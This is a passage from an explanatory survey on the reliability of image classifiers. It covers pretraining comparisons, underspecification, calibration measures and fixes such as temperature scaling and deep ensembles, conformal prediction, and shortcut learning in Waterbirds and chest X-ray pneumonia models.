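Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, started from the idea that one pretrained model should do well on every part of reliability without being specially adjusted for each. They divided reliability into knowing when an answer is uncertain, generalising to new conditions, and adapting to new data from few examples. They then chose ten types of task, with 40 datasets of images and text. In one dataset, a model must find signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. One version uses test photographs from a different country, and another uses test photographs showing more severe disease than any in the training data. Retinal photographs look very different from ordinary web pictures, so they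 are a hard test of whether general pretraining helps with new kinds of images.

The Plex models had up to 1 billion weights and trained on up to 4 billion examples. Tran and colleagues report that the models beat the best earlier results on many of the 40 datasets, even though the earlier systems were often specialised for one task. But Plex combines pretraining with other methods, so these results don't measure what pretraining alone contributes.

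Corso and colleagues, at Stanford, came closer to separating the effects of the methods. They took 234 existing models for the wildlife, satellite and tissue images and trained 287 more. They scored each model by averaging its results on their five measures of reliability, each running from 0 to 1, and judged each method by comparing its best model with the best ordinary one. On average across the three tasks, fine-tuning a pretrained network raised the overall score by about 0.08, as did augmentation with AugMix or a similar method. Combining the answers of several models raised it by 0.12.

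Other methods had narrower effects. Adversarial training was the only one that consistently improved resistance to tampering, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on the wildlife photographs. Methods that use group labels are meant to improve accuracy on shifted images, but they mostly failed to.

The team's summary for CSET distinguishes pretraining from augmentation more sharply than its paper does. According to the summary, almost every change improved only one measure, pretraining was the main exception, and augmentation did not clearly improve calibration or out-of-distribution detection. In the paper, the best models trained with augmentation improved on all the measures for wildlife photographs, with the largest gains in calibration. Part of the difference may be that the paper's claim is about the best models, not typical ones. Judging methods by their best model also favours those that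 had more attempts. For example, each combination of models was the best of 50 random ones, as measured on separate validation images.

The two accounts also differ on which kind of pretraining works best. The summary favours pretraining on pictures paired with text. In the paper's results for wildlife photographs, the most dependable gains on shifted images came from training the network to fill in hidden parts of each picture, which uses no text. Even ordinary pretraining on ImageNet labels helped substantially on all three tasks.

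A more recent comparison by Hesse and colleagues, published in a journal in 2026, covers 326 existing ImageNet models and nine qualities, including the number of weights. To isolate the effect of a training method, they compared models that were otherwise as similar as possible. The table gives some of the averages. The last three columns show accuracy on altered or unusual images as a percentage of ordinary accuracy.

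| Change in training | Ordinary accuracy | Common corruptions | Sketches and other renderings | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled images (vision transformers) | 81% → 84% | 69% → 75% | 61% → 69% | 21% → 17% |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning all weights | 81% → 84% | 67% → 73% | 58% → 73% | 16% → 24% |
| Pretraining without labels, then training only the last layer | 81% → 75% | 66% → 61% | 58% → 59% | 20% → 10% |
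| Adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% | 12% → 52% |
| Training on pictures and text, zero-shot | 81% → 74% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% | 18% → 10% |

Each comparison uses only 11 to 25 models, and some differences could be due to chance. In the column for common corruptions, only the first row passes even a lenient test of statistical significance. Pretraining with full fine-tuning and training with text both improve results on renderings, and these gains are much less likely to be due to chance.

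Training with text greatly improved performance on sketches but not on blurred or noisy images. The models did worse under attack, and their calibration was much worse than that of ordinary models.

In both studies, pretraining followed by fine-tuning improved several parts of reliability, and adversarial training substantially improved resistance to attack. Hesse and colleagues also found a smaller gain in resistance from pretraining with full fine-tuning, whereas Corso and colleagues found a consistent gain only from adversarial training. Corso and colleagues found that pretraining improved calibration, while Hesse and colleagues found a slight worsening that could be due to chance. Both results could be right, because Corso and colleagues averaged calibration over familiar and shifted images, while Hesse and colleagues measured it on ordinary ImageNet images.

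A bigger conflict is over whether the parts of reliability improve together. Hesse and colleagues found that models that rank high on one quality tend to rank high on most others, with calibration as the main exception. Corso and colleagues found almost no relationship between most pairs of measures. They used different tasks, and they also grouped the models by training method and subtracted each group's average before looking for relationships. If pretraining raises two measures at once, that subtraction removes the resulting correlation, whereas Hesse and colleagues' calculation keeps it. The two results are therefore compatible. Choosing a better training method can improve several qualities together, but among models trained by the same method, a high score on one measure does little to predict the others.

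### Equal on the test set, different under stress

Corso and colleagues connect their result to a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. D'Amour's team found that networks trained in nearly identical ways, with equal accuracy on the usual test set, can differ considerably under stress tests, which check how a network handles a particular kind of difficulty. They call this underspecification because the training data and test set do not specify which of these networks training should produce.

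A network has millions of weights, and many different settings of them give the same accuracy on images like those it was trained on. Training starts from random weights, so the setting it reaches depends partly on chance. One network may recognise skis by their shape and another by the snow around them. If nearly all the test photographs show skis on snow, the two networks get the same score. Testing them on pictures of skis without snow, such as in a shop, would reveal the difference.

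The two ResNet-50 networks with 23.9% clean error and mean corruption errors of 76.7% and 80.6% may be an example, although their developers may also have trained them differently. Hesse and colleagues report a more extreme case. A set of modern training recipes left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, at about 80%, and made networks far more resistant to attack. But accuracy on corrupted images, as a share of ordinary accuracy, fell from 50% to about 6%. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the networks had adapted too closely to the training images. Ordinary accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop, which is steep enough to need confirmation by another team.

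Published accuracy is therefore not enough to choose between networks, even two networks with the same design. A hospital that is about to replace its scanners could train several networks and compare them on images from the new machines. It should keep some of those images back for a final check, because the best network's score in the comparison will be partly due to luck.

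## Temperature scaling and deep ensembles: making confidence match the error rate

A hospital that has picked a network for its new scanners still has to decide which of the network's answers a doctor should check. The network's confidence can guide that choice only if it matches how often the network is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

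P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. Out of 100 images with a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated network gets about 80 right.

### Expected calibration error

Few images in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

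ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n is the number of images, nₘ the number in bin m, and acc(m) and conf(m) are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a network classifies 100 images. On 60 of them its confidence is above 0.8 and averages 0.95, and it gets 54 right, or 90%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 0.60, and it gets 28 right, or 70%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

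The ECE depends on how the images are binned. With all 100 images in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.82, so the ECE falls to 0.01 because the overconfidence on one group cancels the underconfidence on the other. Very small bins make the ECE too high. With one image per bin, each bin's accuracy is 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated network with a confidence of 0.8 on every image would get an ECE of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

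The number of bins can change a study's conclusions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared related networks of different accuracy. The more accurate ones seemed better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, so their figures are not directly comparable.

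A useless classifier can also have an ECE of zero. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images for each of its ten labels, so a classifier that ignores the image and gives every label a probability of 0.1 is right on 10% of images, which matches its confidence.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids this second problem by comparing all the probabilities with the correct answer:

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ)²

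The sum runs over the labels, tₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and the result is averaged over all test images. Lower scores are better. Some papers also divide by the number of labels, but the scores below are not divided this way. For the picture with probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for ship, the score is 0.04 if it shows a cat and 1.64 if it shows a ship. The classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 label a probability of 0.1 gets a poor score of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90.

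The score splits into three parts, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how common each label is, and is 0.90 for ten equally common labels. Resolution measures how far the probabilities separate images with different labels. The useless classifier is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so its score stays at 0.90. A lower Brier score does not show which part improved, so researchers often report ECE alongside it.

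ECE and the Brier score can both favour a model that is less useful to the user. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an example of two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who ignores every prediction with a confidence of 0.4 will never make a mistake with the second model, yet both measures favour the first. For a system that may decline to answer, it matters more that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

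### Why training makes networks overconfident

With unlimited training images, the cross-entropy loss would be lowest when the network's probabilities matched the true rates. But a large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly, and Guo and colleagues explain that it can then reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. If the scores for a cat picture double from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0, the answer stays the same, but the probability of "cat" rises from 0.844 to 0.980 and the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02. This near-certainty is justified on the training images, where the network is almost always right, but its confidence stays high on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

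Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them rose, which means its probabilities were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The researchers did not claim to have shown what causes overconfidence. More weight decay kept improving calibration after it had stopped improving accuracy, so someone who chooses the amount by accuracy alone will probably choose too little for good calibration.

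Another remedy is to penalise overconfidence in the loss itself. A simple version is

ℓ(p, y) − β · H(p), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

H is the entropy, which is highest when all the labels have equal probability and zero when one label has a probability of 1. With two labels and β at 0.5, the loss on a training image is lowest when the correct label has a probability of about 0.90. Above that, the loss rises, which discourages high confidence even where it is justified. Other losses target calibration more directly. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one that penalises pairs of images with similar confidence when each confidence is far from its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

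### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. It divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

To find T, a program runs the trained network on labelled images that it did not train on. It keeps all the weights fixed and searches for the value of T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss, which *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes as

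min over T of −Σₙ ln p(yₙ | xₙ; T)

Only one number has to be found, so the search takes a fraction of a second.

If T is 2, the scores 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Any temperature above 1 lowers confidence in this way, while one below 1 raises it, which suits underconfident networks such as the adversarially trained ones in RobustBench.

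Dividing every score by the same positive temperature never changes the top answer, because the division and the softmax both keep the scores in the same order. Accuracy therefore stays the same. Giving each label its own temperature could change the answer. For example, if cat scores 3 and dog scores 1, temperatures of 4 for cat and 1 for dog would change the scores to 0.75 and 1, and the answer would become "dog".

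Guo and colleagues tested the method on several collections of images, including one of 200 bird species:

| Images and network | Error rate, before and after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet (a small, older design) | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Birds, 50-layer ResNet | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
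| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet made far fewer errors than LeNet but had more than three times LeNet's ECE. After temperature scaling, the ResNet's ECE was also lower than LeNet's.

More flexible corrections did worse. One method recombined the scores of all the labels using thousands of adjustable numbers. It fitted the 5,000 held-out images too closely, which raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. Another replaced each probability with the rate observed in its bin. This lowered the ECE to 2.66% but changed some answers, which raised the error rate to 34.78%.

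A single temperature mainly corrects confidence that is too high or too low on average. Zollo and colleagues point out that if a network is overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another, a temperature that improves calibration on one group can worsen it on the other. Classifier B, the X-ray classifier that was wrong on every bedside image, is already calibrated on average, so its best temperature is 1 and its confidence on those images would stay at 0.99. Temperature scaling can also worsen average calibration. Galil and colleagues tested hundreds of ImageNet networks and found that it sometimes increased the ECE.

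### Using disagreement between networks

A single network may be confident about an unfamiliar picture only because of the random weights it started from. Another network with the same design and training images might be just as confident in a different answer. A deep ensemble uses such disagreement as a warning. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training about five networks separately and averaging their probabilities:

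p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

M is the number of networks. Suppose five networks each give a familiar picture a 0.95 probability of being a cat, so their average is also 0.95. If three networks give an unfamiliar picture 0.95 and the other two give it 0.03, the average drops to 0.58.

Each network in the ensemble trains on all the images, but starts from its own random weights and goes through the images in its own random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network a different random sample of the training set, which should make the networks disagree more. The results were worse because each sample contained only about 63% of the distinct images. An ensemble still gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake, which can easily happen if a misleading pattern runs through the training images.

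Using dropout at test time produces varied answers while training and storing only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the numbers inside a network to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. It is normally switched off after training. If it stays on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it classifies the same picture, and a program can average these answers, though this requires many runs per picture. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the method a theoretical basis by showing that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over many possible models according to how well each fits the data.

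### What happens as images get worse

Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, then compared these methods on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They set the temperature on clean images, used ten networks per ensemble, and averaged 128 runs for dropout. The table gives the median over all the corrupted versions, followed for ECE by the 75th percentile.

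| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: Brier score | ImageNet: ECE | ImageNet: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.667 |

Every method got worse as the corruption got stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly damaged images, but its ECE rose sharply as the damage increased further, because a fixed temperature doesn't adjust when the images change. For example, a temperature might make confidence and accuracy match at 90% on clean images. If heavy blur then cuts accuracy to 60% but average confidence only to 75%, the network is overconfident again.

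Deep ensembles were the most dependable. Size alone did not explain their advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong corruption. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computing and storage of one, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

The dropout results on ImageNet show why a second measure is useful. Dropout had a much better ECE than the ordinary network, meaning its confidence was closer to its accuracy. But its Brier score was slightly worse because its probabilities were less informative overall.

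Results on easy images were a poor guide to results on harder ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a different Bayesian method held up best when the researchers rotated or shifted the digits, but they found it hard to make that method work on ImageNet at all. Most methods also gave confident answers when shown letters instead of digits, so better calibration on familiar labels does not solve out-of-distribution detection.

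### Newer network designs

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models and found no such general trend. Vision transformers and another design without convolutions were among the most accurate and best calibrated models, before and after temperature scaling. Their calibration also worsened more slowly than that of other models as images became more corrupted. Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones.

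More pretraining images did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs on ImageNet were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. This agrees with Hesse and colleagues' result on ordinary ImageNet images.

Minderer and colleagues also found that the models best calibrated on clean images tended to be the best calibrated on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on clean images usually does not carry over. But Ovadia's team applied different methods to the same network design, while Minderer's team compared designs. A better design seems to help on both kinds of image, whereas a temperature fitted to clean images helps mainly on clean ones.

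Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet models and agree that some vision transformers do especially well, but they found that the ECE rose with model size in some families and fell in others. Of the training methods, knowledge distillation helped most. It trains a network to reproduce another network's probabilities as well as the correct labels, and it improved calibration even when the other network was badly calibrated.

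Studies disagree about how well calibrated CLIP is. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy, and Galil and colleagues also rated it highly. But the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites a study that found it miscalibrated without further training, and Hesse and colleagues found the same for models of this type. The studies may have used different versions of CLIP, test images or label wordings.

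### Vision-language models that answer in words

Newer vision-language models answer in text, so their confidence has to be taken either from the probabilities of the words they produce or from a number they output when prompted for one. Both methods had problems in 2026 tests.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculated confidence from word probabilities. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, answered 2,000 short questions about photographs. Its average confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%, which gives an ECE of 0.443. Every answer had a confidence of at least 0.9. Lowering every confidence to 0.556 would reduce the ECE to zero but would not help anyone find the wrong answers. The researchers warn that some of this overconfidence may come from how they calculated confidence, because the probability of a very short answer can be close to 1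 whether or not the model is well calibrated. A much smaller model had an ECE of 0.228, and its confidence varied enough to carry some information. On a second set of images, the smaller model was underconfident, and no single confidence threshold worked on both sets for either model.

Training can instead target the confidence that the model states. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trained two versions of a newer model, Qwen3-VL, this way. The researchers also examined 1,000 answers by hand to find out why some were wrong despite high confidence. The main cause was that the model described things absent from the picture or misread what was there, but faulty reasoning also played a part.

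*VL-Calibration*'s training may not make the stated confidence depend on how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) asked models to write down what they saw and how they reasoned, then rate their confidence in each from 0 to 10. The researchers varied parts of that account and measured how much the ratings changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which AugMix also uses. For the original 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL, the rating for what it saw changed little (a divergence of 0.1 or less) in about 64% to 73% of cases. After calibration training, this rose to between 70% and 79%. Such ratings are unlikely to reveal that the model has misread a particular picture, though they could still be right on average, for example if the model gives lower ratings to harder types of question.

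### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertain answers. Instead of one label with a confidence, it returns a set of labels that contains the correct one at a rate chosen in advance. It works with any trained network, even a badly calibrated one. For a rate of 90%, the steps in a common version are:

1. Take n labelled images that the network did not train on, such as 99.
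2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to its correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 images this is the 90th. Call it q.
4. For a new image, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For the picture with probabilities of 0.629 for cat, 0.231 for dog and 0.140 for ship, the answer is "cat or dog".

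The guarantee comes from counting. The new image also has a score for its correct label, although nobody knows it yet. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the correct label. (Tied scores can only raise the chance.)

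The argument requires the new and old images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from the same collection meet this condition, but images from a new scanner generally do not. The guarantee also does not cover images that have no correct label on the list.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over images and over the random choice of held-out images, so the chance of a correct set can be higher or lower for a particular image. For example, if the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 90,000 of a hospital's 99,000 fixed-machine X-rays and for none of its 1,000 bedside ones, the overall rate is 90% but the rate for bedside patients is zero.

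The guarantee also does not require the sets to be useful. A program could meet a 90% target without looking at the picture, by returning every label 90% of the time and no labels the other 10%. Reports on conformal prediction therefore need to give the size of the sets as well as how often they contain the true label. A better network can meet the same target with smaller sets.

The hospital could give the bedside group its own 90% guarantee by calculating a separate q from bedside images alone. This takes at least nine labelled bedside images, or 99 for a 99% guarantee, and many more to keep the result from depending heavily on which images the hospital chose. The hospital would also have to know beforehand that bedside images needed separate treatment.

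## Waterbirds and chest X-rays: good averages that hide a failing group

A network can fail on a whole group of images because it learned a misleading clue that gave the right answer on nearly all the others. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. To study shortcuts, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, an image collection in which they knew the shortcut and every image it affected (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019).

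They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

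A program that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, an accuracy of 95%. It would be wrong about every landbird over water and every waterbird over land, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero.

Real networks use the bird as well as the background. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, it had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training images. Waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of those images, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

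### Training on the worst group

If averaging hides the failure, training can minimise the loss of the worst group instead. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

min over w of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)

Here g is a group, n_g is the number of training images in it, and the sum runs over those images. In the earlier X-ray example, ordinary training favoured a change that made every bedside answer wrong. That change would raise the worst group's average loss from 0.16 to about 4, so group DRO would reject it.

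Switching abruptly to whichever group is worst at each step makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjust them gradually. The program picks a group at random, takes an image from it, calculates the loss ℓ, and makes two updates:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q ℓ), then divide all the group weights by their sum

w ← w − η q_g ∂ℓ/∂w

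The step size for the group weights is η_q. Suppose η_q is 0.1, each of the four groups has a weight of 0.25, and the program draws an image of a waterbird over land with a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to 0.289, and the other three fall to 0.237 each. While the group's losses stay higher than the others', its weight keeps growing and its images influence the network more.

The method works much better with strong regularisation, which means keeping the network from fitting its training images perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms on Waterbirds: weight decay 10,000 times stronger than usual, and stopping after a single pass through the training images.

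| Training settings | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass through the images | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

With the usual settings, both networks classified every training image correctly. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve. It still helped on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. On CelebA, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with the usual settings, and strong weight decay raised group DRO's to 86.7%.

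Regularisation alone made ordinary training worse. A network that cannot fit every image will get some wrong, and errors on rare kinds of image add the least to the average loss that ordinary training minimises. With strong weight decay, the ordinary Waterbirds network correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for the network trained with group DRO.

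Small groups are also easier to memorise, so a low training loss on them is a less reliable sign of low loss on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C at 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds over land and 0.03 for the largest group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

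### Throwing away most of the training images

Balancing the groups before training is simpler. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total, and the background no longer predicts the label. Although this discards 95% of the training images, the network had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. Group DRO scored 87.1% in the same tests, a difference within the variation between runs. Keeping all the images but drawing equally from each group gave 87.6%.

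Ordinary training scored a surprisingly high 85.5%. The network was again a pretrained ResNet-50, but Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images held back from training. Sagawa and colleagues had also tuned ordinary training on validation images, over a narrower range of settings, and reached only 63.7%. Much of the apparent advantage of special methods can therefore come from how thoroughly researchers tune the ordinary network.

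That tuning needs validation images with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. These figures are averages over four collections, two of which contain text. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between trained networks than for training them.

Balancing does not always match group DRO. On a collection of sentence pairs, group DRO scored 78.0% and the best balancing method scored 69.6%. The misleading clue in these pairs, a word such as "never", appears in only a small share of the sentences. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing the clue completely was not worth losing so much training data.

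### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned what the birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested an ordinary Waterbirds network on birds against a plain grey background, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A second network, trained on images in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% with the backgrounds removed.

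The fault therefore seemed to lie mostly in the last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, some describing the bird and others the background, and the last layer combines them into a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so the new layer gives more weight to the bird.

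The table shows their comparison on Waterbirds, with some figures taken from the papers that introduced the methods. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains on images without group labels. It trains a first network briefly, treats the images that network gets wrong as those where the shortcut fails, and gives them more weight when training a second network.

| Method | Worst group | Average | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images |
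|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | No | No |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | No | Yes, for tuning |
| Equal-sized groups | 89.1% | – | Yes | Yes, for tuning |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | Yes | Yes, for tuning |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | No | Yes, for tuning and training |

Last-layer retraining has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on validation images, which the other methods use only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has images with group labels should train on them rather than only tune. The Waterbirds validation set also has an unusually large share of images from the rare groups, because Sagawa and colleagues gave half of each kind of bird the "wrong" background so that they could measure those groups accurately. A hospital that set aside a random part of its own X-rays would get few rare cases, which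 would make tuning less dependable.

All the special methods lose some average accuracy. If backgrounds stayed as they were in training, the network with the new last layer would misclassify 5.8% of images and the ordinary one 1.9%, because the ordinary one relies more on the background, which is a useful clue in that case. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often the clue will fail in use and how much harm those failures do.

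The method also depends on the earlier layers having learned the right features, which doesn't always happen. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a simple handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network did not learn enough about the vehicles for a new last layer to tell them apart well.

### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

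Medical images can contain shortcuts that are just as effective, though nobody planted them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% carried a pneumonia label, and Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. They tested the networks on X-rays from a third US hospital system, Indiana University's, where the rate was 1.0%.

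The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885, but even 0.885 is well below 0.931.

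Separate results for the two training hospitals help explain the drop. The same network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, both far lower than on the two together. In about 73% of the possible pairs in the combined images, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, gave an AUC of 0.861.

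Zech and colleagues found that a network could correctly identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from both. The labels that mark the left and right sides of an X-ray were among the clues. Networks could also identify the department within Mount Sinai, which matters because ward patients and emergency patients differ in how likely they are to have pneumonia.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was to blame, the researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one set the rate was 5% at both hospitals, while in others one hospital had most of the cases. Networks trained with a roughly tenfold difference in rates did better than those trained with equal rates on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than the original drop,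 which could also have come from differences in patients, equipment or labelling. The experiment does not show which marks in the images the pneumonia network used.

### Is ordinary training good enough for a new source?

Training a network on X-rays from several hospitals in the hope that it will do well at another is an example of domain generalisation. A domain is a source or type of image, such as one hospital's X-rays. In domain generalisation, the test domain is absent from training. Researchers have proposed many methods for finding patterns shared by all the training domains.

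*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods, including group DRO, with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Every method had the same network designs and 20 random choices of settings for each test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They also chose the settings in three ways, since a method's result depends on what its users may look at while tuning it:

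| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best other method | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| One training domain at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by even one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published result on all four collections where the researchers compared them. They attribute this to a larger network, more data augmentation and careful tuning, and say other methods might also improve with the same changes.

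The result does not contradict the gains on Waterbirds, where the test images come from the same four groups as the training images, in different proportions. Group DRO can give more weight to a group in the training data, but not to a domain that is missing from it. Methods that use group labels also mostly failed on new sources in the comparison by Corso and colleagues.

One collection in the study, of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue, did resemble Waterbirds. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features for which the same last layer works best in every training domain, scored 70.2% on these digits, against 58.5% for ordinary training. It had this advantage only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on images from the test domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, both methods scored about 52%. As in the experiments by Idrissi and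 colleagues, ignoring a shortcut required some images where the shortcut fails.

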